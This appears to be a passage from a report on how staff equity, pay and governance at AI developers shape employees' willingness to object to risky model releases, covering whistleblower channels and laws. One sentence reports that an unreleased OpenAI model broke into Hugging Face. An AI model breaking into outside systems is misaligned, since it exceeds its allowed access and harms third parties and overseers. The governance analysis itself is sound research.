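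Pierson could raise concerns but had no power over the decision. The authorised representatives had some formal power, since they made decisions for the regulator, but they worked for the company they were checking. In a 2021 letter quoted by Stars and Stripes (2021), an FAA official wrote that Boeing's influence over how members of the unit were appointed and managed provided "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence".

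Conditions seem to have improved after Congress changed the law in 2020. Each representative got a named contact at the FAA, and Boeing put those who did the most certification work under specialist supervisors. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* (2022) reports that 13.9% of respondents had encountered interference, down from 40.1% in 2019, and 24.1% had some fear of retaliation, down from 37.1%. An outside firm ran the later survey and the questions had changed, so the true improvement could be smaller or larger. In 2024, an expert panel quoted by The Air Current still saw opportunities for retaliation through salaries and the rankings that affect who is temporarily laid off first.

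Employees who expect a smaller raise after causing a delay may keep quiet about safety concerns, even if no one offers them anything for their silence. An AI developer could give its safety team the right to block a release and still have this problem. If the executives who want the release also decide the team's promotions and equity grants, its members have a reason not to use that right.

### How to tell the effects apart

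Support for a release can rise in a staff survey even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees and half of them think its next release is too risky. Over a year, 200 of the objectors leave and the company replaces them with people who don't object. Another 100 objectors stay but start hiding their views because they are worried about their equity. A survey would now show 80% support, up from 50%, while true support would be 70%.

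A researcher could detect selection by following the same people over time and asking those who leave what they thought of the release. Silencing is harder to detect, but a strong sign of it would be a large gap between what people say under their own names and what they say in a survey their employer can't trace.

Persuasion by money is the hardest to identify, because people can sincerely believe something that also benefits them. Researchers could compare employees who do similar jobs and have seen the same test results, but hold very different amounts of equity because they joined a few months apart. If those with more equity consistently thought the releases were safer, and the two groups had held similar views when they joined, the money would be a likely reason for the difference.

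## Pay, equity and leaving at AI developers

How far equity could sway an employee's view of a release depends on how much the employee holds, when it vests and whether they can sell it. Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, 2026, provided the most complete information so far about the equity that staff at a leading AI developer hold.

### What staff hold

Anthropic pays its staff partly in stock options and restricted stock units, which are shares promised to employees once they meet conditions such as a period of service. The final prospectus lists options on about 1.77 billion shares and about 1.03 billion stock units, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). At the listing price of $83, these were worth $232.5 billion, or an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

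Few employees hold close to that average. The prospectus doesn't show how the awards are distributed, but *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates by Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) cites a CNBC figure of at least 400 employees with more than $100 million. If Hill.com is roughly right, the median employee holds around $10 million. The $232.5 billion figure excludes shares that staff already own outright, and doesn't subtract taxes or the $5.2 billion it would cost to exercise the options.

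None of the stock units had met their service condition when the company listed. They were worth about $85 billion, or $16 million per employee on average.

There is less information about the other developers. OpenAI is still private, but the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that its stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes cash pay in the high six or seven figures for top researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Meta reportedly offered some people packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. As recently as May 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) put the top of the reported range at $10 million.

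A delayed model should affect staff wealth less at Google DeepMind and Meta than at Anthropic. Almost all of Anthropic's value depends on its models, while staff at the other two receive shares in companies that earn most of their money from advertising. If a developer's AI models account for a fifth of its parent company's value, a delay that makes the models worth 5% less lowers the share price by only 1%.

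### Vesting and selling

Employees who leave before a minimum period usually get no equity. At Anthropic the minimum is six months, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left after four. OpenAI had the same rule until December 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported that it had dropped the minimum for new staff. Google and Meta have offered AI researchers stock that vests quickly, and Kahn and Goldman say some researchers can turn it into cash within months.

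A minimum period before any equity vests makes it especially expensive to leave just before that period ends. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million in equity that vests evenly over four years, with nothing for anyone who leaves in the first six months. Someone who has worked there for four months can earn $500,000 in equity by staying for two more. After that, they earn about $167,000 every two months. Removing the minimum makes it cheaper for a new employee to resign over a safety concern, although companies seem to have removed it mainly to attract recruits.

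Until a developer lists its shares, staff can usually sell them only when the company allows it. Current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that some Anthropic employees also sold shares privately to investors. Controlling these sales gives a company some power even over former staff, because their vested equity may be worth little to them if they can't sell it.

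A listing weakens that power only gradually. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was planning to let existing shareholders sell in the offering while considering unusually long restrictions on later sales. But Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, proposed a sale of 825 million shares, less than 3% of them from existing stockholders.

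Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 earnings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) puts the first batch at up to 316 million shares, including those of former staff and consultants. In early December, most employees' wealth therefore still depended on the company's share price. American law bars people from trading on important information that the public doesn't have, so an employee who has just seen alarming test results may be unable to sell before the company decides whether to release the model.

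Once staff have sold their shares, wealth may make them more independent. Someone with $5 million in an ordinary investment fund can afford to resign, and loses nothing if the employer's share price falls. But wealthy people don't necessarily feel secure. A financial adviser quoted in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* said engineers with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their luck changed. Kanchwala's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* cites a report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried that sudden wealth could distract staff from the safety mission.

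### What a delay costs an employee

An employee with $3 million in equity loses $150,000 if the company's value falls by 5%. That is nearly three years' pay at the median wage in Lewis's Massachusetts survey. The offer of a bonus barely changed workers' opinion of a new technology in Armstrong and colleagues' survey experiment, but the experiment didn't specify the amount. Nobody knows whether $150,000 would have a much bigger effect on an AI researcher, but it would be strange to assume that it would have none.

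A serious accident could cost the same employee far more. Suppose it would cut the company's value by 60%, for a loss of $1.8 million. If *d* is the fraction of value lost through the delay and *a* the fraction lost in an accident, the delay pays for itself when it lowers the chance of an accident by more than

*d* / *a* = 0.05 / 0.60 ≈ 8.3 percentage points.

An employee who cared only about the shares' expected value would therefore release a model with a 5% chance of causing the accident, even if the delay would remove the risk completely. The people the accident might hurt would presumably want a much lower threshold for delaying the release.

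The 5% is invented, and the true cost of a delay is hard to observe. The company told investors in its prospectus that safeguards against model theft had delayed training of a frontier model by more than a month, EconoTimes reports, yet the shares closed their first day 17% above the listing price. They had fallen 13% since the opening trade that day. Someone whose shares were worth $3 million at the listing price lost about $520,000 between the opening trade and the close, more than three times the cost of the imagined delay. Employees may therefore respond more to what they expect a delay to cost them, or to what colleagues say about it, than to its actual cost.

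The richest employees also may not be the easiest to sway. A 5% fall costs someone with $44 million about $2.2 million, but they still have nearly $42 million and may not care much. A newer colleague who has $3 million on paper and hopes to buy a house could easily care more about losing $150,000.

### Whether staff have bargaining power

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers. He attributed their successes to a coherent shared culture and to strong bargaining power, since companies were competing for a limited supply of people with the right skills. He was unsure whether the culture or the bargaining power would last.

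Competition for researchers has become fiercer since then. In 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a month, according to Axios. Such departures stall projects and unsettle the colleagues who remain, so managers have good reason to keep researchers happy. Many researchers told Axios that, besides money, they care about access to computing power and influence over what gets built. Meta spent heavily on recruits for its superintelligence team, but several left soon afterwards. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow their dismissed chief executive to Microsoft, which showed how much power they had as a group.

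Anthropic's staff also have a little formal power over how the company is governed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting employees overrule the independent trust that chooses most of the board, but only together with the founders. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, says the employees' special shares carry votes on specified protections. This power could also work against caution, because employees have a very large financial interest in the company and the trustees have none.

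The opposite view is that staff have much less power than their pay suggests. Those with unvested equity lose money by leaving. Confidentiality agreements can stop staff who leave from sharing the evidence for their concerns, so the public hears that they are worried but not exactly why. Some staff are also less free than others to join a competitor. California, where most of the large American developers are based, voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, but Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to such agreements for up to a year.

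Many staff also believe that whoever replaced them would care less about safety. Someone who believes this can't easily threaten to resign, because they would expect their leaving to make things worse. The belief may well be true of some people, and it can keep staff in their jobs even if managers don't encourage it. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as understanding the risks but "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible.

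Staff may also lose power as AI gets better at AI research. Some researchers told Axios that they expect their expertise to command a premium only for a limited time. If they are right, their threats to leave could weaken just as the models become more dangerous. This expectation also gives them a reason to earn as much as possible now.

Both views seem partly right, because bargaining power depends on what staff are asking for. A rival will often replace the equity a researcher loses by leaving, so a threat to join another developer is credible and would cost the researcher little to carry out. Nobody makes a similar offer to a researcher who wants to leave the industry because they think all developers are moving too fast. Staff who object to the race itself therefore get much less help from the job market than staff who think their employer is worse than its competitors.

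Staff who want faster releases have the same bargaining power as those who want caution. A researcher who is tired of delays can move to a less cautious company, so a developer that holds back its best model might lose some of the people who built it. Executives who worry about losing them have another reason to release it. Scarce skills make staff harder to ignore, but this helps safety only if enough of the staff with those skills want caution.

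### Who joins which company

A company's reputation for safety affects who works there. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future powerful AI, resigned, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month to do nearly the same job. Lazzaro saw the move as a sign that a company's commitment to safety might start to matter in recruitment, and noted that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over similar concerns.

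When Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI lost a critic and Anthropic gained someone who presumably preferred its approach. A survey comparing support for release decisions at the two companies would partly reflect moves like his.

High pay can weaken selection for people who care about the mission. Axios cites a source who said that Amodei was concerned about new recruits coming for the money instead of the mission. People who joined Anthropic when it was small took a risk on an unproven company, whereas those who joined shortly before the listing could reasonably expect to become rich. If this is right, newer staff would be less worried about safety than longer-serving staff.

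Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee AI systems, wrote of AI developers in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff have often been at their company longest, so they probably hold the most equity. If Marks is right, any complacency caused by large holdings doesn't outweigh everything else that affects their views. But this is one insider's impression, and it concerns the danger of AI in general. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still want their company to release its next model, perhaps because they fear its competitors more.

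### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity. Company documents that Vox published later that month showed that OpenAI could also bar former staff from the sales where they could sell their equity, and that it gave some people only a week to sign.

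The usual financial reason to stay quiet is that criticism might lower the value of one's shares, but the loss to any one person is normally tiny. If a critical article reduces the company's value by 0.1%, a former employee with $3 million in equity loses $3,000. Under the exit terms, the same person could lose the whole $3 million. The terms therefore created a very strong incentive for silence among people who had already left and would otherwise have been the freest to speak.

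Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement for departing staff, and expected this to cost him vested equity worth about $1.7 million, which he put at around 85% of his family's net worth.

OpenAI backed down within days of the first article. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Vox then reported that his signature was on incorporation documents that gave the company such powers. OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. The company also released most former staff from the promise not to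 criticise it.

OpenAI's quick reversal of its policy suggests that staff have some power once the public is watching. The company was competing for researchers, and its current employees had just learned what they might have to sign when they left. But the terms had already lasted for years, because most of the people who knew about them had promised to keep them secret. The threat to take people's equity could also work even if OpenAI would never have carried it out.

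### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon worked on training methods at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. In September 2026, after four months at Anthropic, he resigned in a post that millions of people read. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and urged other researchers to call for different conditions. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested.

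"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. This makes his warning more credible, because people often suspect AI staff of exaggerating the dangers to make their products sound powerful. He still held equity in OpenAI, but it seems unlikely that he stood to gain from hurting a competitor, since he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly and argued that the whole industry was moving too fast. If his warning led to strict regulation, his remaining shares would probably fall in value.

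Coxon lost his equity because he left Anthropic early, and the company didn't threaten to take anything from him for speaking. He could have had some of the equity by waiting two months and then publishing the same post. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had already earned his equity and risked losing it by keeping his freedom to criticise his former employer after he left. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was mainly worried about what the pressure to race would do later, so his resignation wasn't an objection to a particular release.

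Two colleagues, Marks and Evan Hubinger, agreed with him publicly and kept their jobs. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Both probably hold a lot of equity, so equity doesn't silence everyone. However, Anthropic itself warns investors about catastrophic and existential risks, and staff may find it much easier to repeat a general concern that their employer shares than to say that a specific model failed a specific test.

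None of these cases can show how many employees wanted to object but stayed silent. Reporters hear about the people who speak, and Kokotajlo and Coxon became well known because they gave up, or were prepared to give up, a lot of money. Many people who leave without criticising their employer may have nothing to criticise.

OpenAI's reversal offers a partial test of whether the agreements kept former staff from criticising the company. Most were released from them at about the same time, so a researcher could count how many criticised the company before and after. A sharp rise would suggest that the agreements had an effect, though the publicity in May 2024 might have encouraged people to speak anyway. No such count is known, and it would miss anyone who stayed quiet to protect the value of equity they still held.

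### Ways to change the incentive

One proposal is to tie bonuses to safety. Microsoft similarly made part of its senior executives' pay depend on cybersecurity in 2024, after hackers broke into its email service. But it is hard to choose what to reward. If staff earn a bonus for a year without incidents, they have a reason not to report any. If they earn one for finding dangerous behaviour, they have a reason to exaggerate minor problems. Paying for completed tests avoids both problems but may lead staff to run a lot of easy tests. Good release decisions are just as hard to reward directly, since a reckless release will often turn out fine.

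Another is for employees to pledge their equity to charity. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of theirs, which Fore estimates could total more than $100 billion. The pledge probably weakens the financial incentive by less than 80%, because donors care what happens to the money. If someone pledges a fraction *p* of their equity and values a donated dollar at *g* times a dollar kept, the incentive that remains is

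(1 − *p*) + *p* × *g*.

With *p* at 0.8 and *g* at 0.5, this is 0.6, so the pledge removes only 40% of the incentive. If a founder values donations as highly as personal wealth, the pledge removes none of it. It might make the incentive harder to resist, because a founder can tell themselves that a higher share price will save lives. A pledge also doesn't reduce anyone's power over releases. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that the founders could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say over the controlling vote.

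A company could instead compensate staff when it delays a model, much as the researchers in Sialkot paid the football cutters. This is more realistic for a small group than for a large workforce, where it would be extremely expensive. If the $232.5 billion in Anthropic's employee awards fell in value by 5%, compensating staff would cost about $11.6 billion, which other shareholders would bear on top of their own losses. Staff might also start to favour delays if the compensation were too generous.

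The most practical proposal is probably to pay risk evaluators in cash instead of equity, so that they neither gain from a release nor lose from a delay. If a developer has 50 evaluators who each receive $600,000 a year in equity, replacing it with cash would cost $30 million a year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion, and a company with that much cash could easily afford it.

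The company would first have to decide who counts as an evaluator. That would be useful in itself, because the company would have to say openly whose judgement can stop a release. But it would also make moving between safety work and other teams awkward. Many evaluators already hold equity that they can't yet sell, and the company could give them the right to exchange it for a diversified fund.

Recruitment is a bigger problem. The average exercise price of Anthropic's outstanding options is $2.91, and the shares listed at $83, about 28 times as much. Evaluators who had taken cash instead of options would have seen their colleagues become far richer. Good candidates might avoid the job unless the company paid them a premium, and those who took it might resent the deal. But a job with less chance of a fortune might attract people who care more about the work.

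Evaluators paid a fixed salary in cash also depend on their employer, as Boeing's authorised representatives did. They can still worry about promotion, or about costing everyone else 5% of their savings. Anthropic applies a stricter rule to its trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and don't answer to its executives. But the trustees don't run the company from day to day, and the staff who know a model best have money at stake.

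## How staff at AI developers can object

An evaluator with no financial stake still needs a way to report a bad test result. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they test models for catastrophic risks and decide whether to go ahead. These documents show where, at least on paper, staff can influence a release decision.

### Who tests, who advises and who decides

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, internal experts assess the risks of the company's models and draft a Risk Report. The company then asks for internal feedback on weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to develop or deploy. They send their decision, the report and the feedback to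 the board and to the trust that chooses most of its members. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

This is a fairly strong form of consultation, because the directors can see what staff told the executives. The timing is a problem, though, because Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with each release, and cover models that are already public. Staff may therefore be commenting on a model that customers have used for weeks. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a much more capable model, but the policy requires staff feedback only for Risk Reports.

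At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then makes a recommendation. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes the group as a committee of OpenAI staff whom the company's framework doesn't name. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. The framework denies the group any power to "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

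Other OpenAI employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for some highly sensitive material, but no one is required to ask for their views.

These arrangements may change soon. In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, partly because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. No new version is known, and OpenAI was still applying the old one in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1. It is also unclear who does the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

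The one paragraph on governance in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures" but no way for an ordinary researcher to object. Frontier Risk's outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this section "thin". Google (2026) adds that a Launch Review forum approves model releases, alongside a council of senior managers and Alphabet directors. Google's general ethics helpline lets employees report misconduct but not take part in release decisions.

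| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Ordinary employee's degree of voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff who give feedback, and usually outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Information, and consultation for those asked |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Information, on request |
| Google DeepMind | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | Launch Review forum | None stated |

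None of these frameworks lets ordinary staff make decisions jointly with management or veto them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to having a veto, since the officer and the chief executive decide together, but the policy doesn't cover disagreements between them. When AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, reviewed the company's reporting policy, the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the founders.

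### Seeing the evidence and reporting a broken rule

Anthropic promises to share complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, about 4% of its staff, and lightly redacted versions with everyone who has regular clearance. The 200 can compare the complete report with the public one and complain if the company has hidden too much. Such a complaint could matter because Anthropic has to get an external review if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the redactions would stop an outside researcher from judging the risk. But staff receive the final report, so many of them will see the evidence only after the executives have decided.

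Anthropic's staff can also report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under their own names or anonymously. They can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer, and can take complaints about the officer to a board member. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board every quarter, including on reports it couldn't substantiate. An outside firm runs the anonymous system, which staff can reach from a personal device. According to Anthropic (2026), an update published in March also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help those who are unsure.

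The channel is for reporting rule-breaking, as AIWI points out, but a release can be dangerous without breaking any rules. Anthropic's policy also contains fewer firm rules than it used to. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It now publishes safety goals that are "not hard commitments". An employee who could once have reported a missing safeguard as a breach may now only be able to raise it as a disagreement with the chief executive.

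OpenAI's staff can raise concerns about breaches of the Preparedness Framework and about how the company carries it out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company might detect a safety incident. An employee who sees a model misbehave therefore has a clear way to report it. It is less clear how an employee who has seen no incident but thinks the company is moving too fast can raise that concern.

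### Asking staff what a model can do

Developers do ask their staff about models before judging the risks, but they ask a different question. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the independent evaluator METR, examined Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher and so posed very little risk of automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so they couldn't show its limits, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

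Such a survey uses staff as measuring instruments. They work with the model all day and may notice weaknesses that a test would miss. But 16 people is a small sample. If all of them had given the same answer, the largest share *q* of the whole staff who might disagree, at 95% confidence, would satisfy

(1 − *q*)¹⁶ = 0.05,

which gives *q* ≈ 17%. This also assumes that the company chose them at random. And their answers had consequences, because a finding that the model had crossed the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it was safe. Employees who knew this had a reason, conscious or not, to underrate the model. Anthropic itself acknowledged that ruling out the threshold took judgements "more subjective than we would like", and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

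The capability survey doesn't show whether staff want a model released. An employee who thinks a model can't replace a junior researcher may still oppose its release, for example because it helps people break into computers. In another internal survey, Anthropic asked 132 engineers and researchers how they used Claude in their work, which doesn't show their views on releasing it either. No developer is known to have published a survey asking staff whether it should release a particular model. Adding that question to the capability survey and sending the anonymous answers to the board would take very little effort.

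### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, soon after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, 13 current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four signatories still employed at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests that they did not feel safe objecting openly. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. It made four requests.

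| Request to companies | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Don't ban criticism over risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity | OpenAI released most former staff from such terms. Anthropic promises that any non-disparagement clause will leave people free to raise safety concerns |
| Provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly adopted. OpenAI and Anthropic take anonymous reports, but the company receives them first |
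| Support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Some Anthropic staff criticise the industry openly, but nobody has measured how free staff feel elsewhere |
| Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No developer is known to have agreed |

Companies have moved furthest on the request that was easiest to grant. The fourth request, to let employees disclose confidential information publicly when other routes have failed, is the hardest to grant because the employee would decide when that point had been reached. A company could reasonably worry that someone would publish a trade secret or details of a dangerous capability after losing an ordinary argument. But unless companies grant this request, employees bound by confidentiality agreements still can't show the public their evidence.

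*What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published in the technology newsletter Platformer, shows how a lack of specifics weakens a warning. The article was sympathetic to the signatories but found their allegations thin. The only specific complaint it found in the press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but after the New York Times published the claim, the company acknowledged that it had run early trials before a joint safety board reviewed them. The complaint was largely right, but readers could not have known that on the day it was published.

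### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with part of the problem the letter described. It protects some staff who report a danger even if the company has broken no other law. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and come from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The act also protects these staff if they report breaches of the act itself.

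The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator clearly qualifies. A researcher like Coxon, who worked on training methods, might not, and a salesperson who sees an alarming email almost certainly doesn't. The act protects covered employees if they go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not if they go to a journalist.

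If a covered employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month on the investigation, and inform officers and directors every quarter. The monthly update is a small requirement, but it is useful because people who hear nothing back have little reason to report again.

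The act also requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish under it, so staff can report a breach of that framework to the state. But this framework may not be the document that governs releases. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework under the act, and refers readers to its Preparedness Framework for details of how it makes deployment decisions. Anthropic likewise covers the act's requirements in a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If OpenAI executives ignored the company's Safety Advisory Group, they might therefore have broken a company promise but not the law. No court is known to have ruled on this.

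New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly sets duties for developers and adds little for staff directly. The state's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, including employees who don't work on safety. Illinois has a similar general law. The state's SB 315 will also require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the auditors interview staff in private, they could hear objections that staff never raise through a hotline.

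The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would extend protection across the country. It would protect employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. Companies couldn't use employment contracts to make staff waive these rights. Congress is not known to have passed the bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it hasn't become law when the current session ends in early January.

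Anthropic's stock market listing has given its staff another way to object. American law protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay them a share of large penalties. These provisions cover misleading investors, not releasing a dangerous model. But Anthropic now makes detailed statements to investors about its safety practices, and an employee who knows that one of them is false can report it to the Commission.

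The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer can use it, including people in California. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but an engineer in San Francisco with an American employer probably can't rely on it for legal protection. The directive goes further than SB 53 in that it can protect covered staff who go public after internal and official reports have failed, or when the danger is imminent. This is close to the letter's fourth request.

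### Whether the channels work

No AI developer is known to publish how many safety concerns its staff raise, how many it upholds or whether any of them changed a release. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether staff trust and use a company's hotline, even if it is well designed. A count alone would be ambiguous, because ten reports in a year could mean that a company has many problems or that its staff feel safe reporting small ones.

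Independent ratings mostly assess whistleblowing policies, because raters can't see the results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found in summer 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers that had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Anthropic has since published its policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, though AIWI notes that its rules for other misconduct remained private. A published policy helps staff check what protection they have before speaking up, but it doesn't show that managers follow it.

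Boeing's surveys of its authorised representatives are a better model because they asked about interference and fear of retaliation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, similarly lists as a sign of a healthy risk culture anonymous surveys showing that staff know the reporting channels and feel comfortable using them. No developer is known to have published results from such surveys. The first official numbers may come from California, where SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised, aggregated information about staff reports every year from 2027.

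### A vote or a veto

Some of these weaknesses would matter less if staff could block a release. A safety team with a veto would probably see the evidence earlier, because executives would need its consent to meet a launch date. The public would also have more reason to trust a release that the team could have stopped but didn't. Howard and Schneider's point that informal influence needs formal rights behind it applies most when a profitable model fails a test.

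A vote of all staff is much harder to defend. Voters would need the test results, some of which could help an attacker or a rival, so the company would have to accept a serious risk of leaks or hold an uninformed vote. The equity problem is also worst here. Platformer interpreted the staff revolt that returned Sam Altman to OpenAI in 2023 as a sign that most employees preferred a conventional start-up, partly because its commercial prospects made their equity worth millions. That revolt was over a chief executive rather than a model, but staff with large holdings are also unlikely to be neutral about delaying a release.

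One objection to anonymous staff votes and safety-team vetoes is that they could weaken accountability. Directors have legal duties and can lose their seats, but an employee who votes anonymously can't be held accountable for it. A veto could also make executives less careful if they came to see catching problems as the safety team's job.

How much a veto slows a company down depends on how many people must agree to use it. If each of *n* evaluators objects with probability *p*, and at least *k* objections block a release, the chance of blocking it is

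Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*.

Take nine evaluators who each object to 60% of unsafe models and, by mistake, to 10% of safe ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| Objections needed | Safe models blocked | Unsafe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61% | Nearly all |
| 3 of 9 | 5% | 97% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.1% | 73% |

Letting any one evaluator block a release would stop most of the company's safe models, and requiring a majority to object would let through more than a quarter of the unsafe ones. Requiring three objectors, still a minority, works much better than either rule. The calculation assumes that evaluators make mistakes independently, which is too optimistic because they share tests and talk to each other. Still, it suggests that a minority of the safety team should be able to trigger some action.

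Staff could have a power weaker than a permanent veto. For example, three evaluators might be able to delay a release for two weeks, during which the chief executive would have to answer their objection in writing and the board would have to decide whether to go ahead. The directors would stay accountable, and the delay would last longer than two weeks only if the board agreed that there was a problem. OpenAI's framework rules out this kind of power for its advisory group. Urgent releases would need an exception, for instance when a new model fixes a dangerous flaw in the old one, and executives would be tempted to call every release urgent. The Boeing case suggests that someone other than those executives would also have to set the evaluators' pay and promotions.

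## How staff responded to actual decisions, 2018 to 2026

Staff at AI developers have no veto, so those who object to a decision have signed letters, resigned, talked to reporters and, in London, sought union recognition. The best-known cases since 2018 concern military contracts, advertising, the dismissal of a chief executive and the general speed of AI development. None is a clear example of staff opposing the release of a particular dangerous model, so the cases are better evidence of what kind of pressure works on a developer than of how staff would respond to such a release.

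### Google and Project Maven

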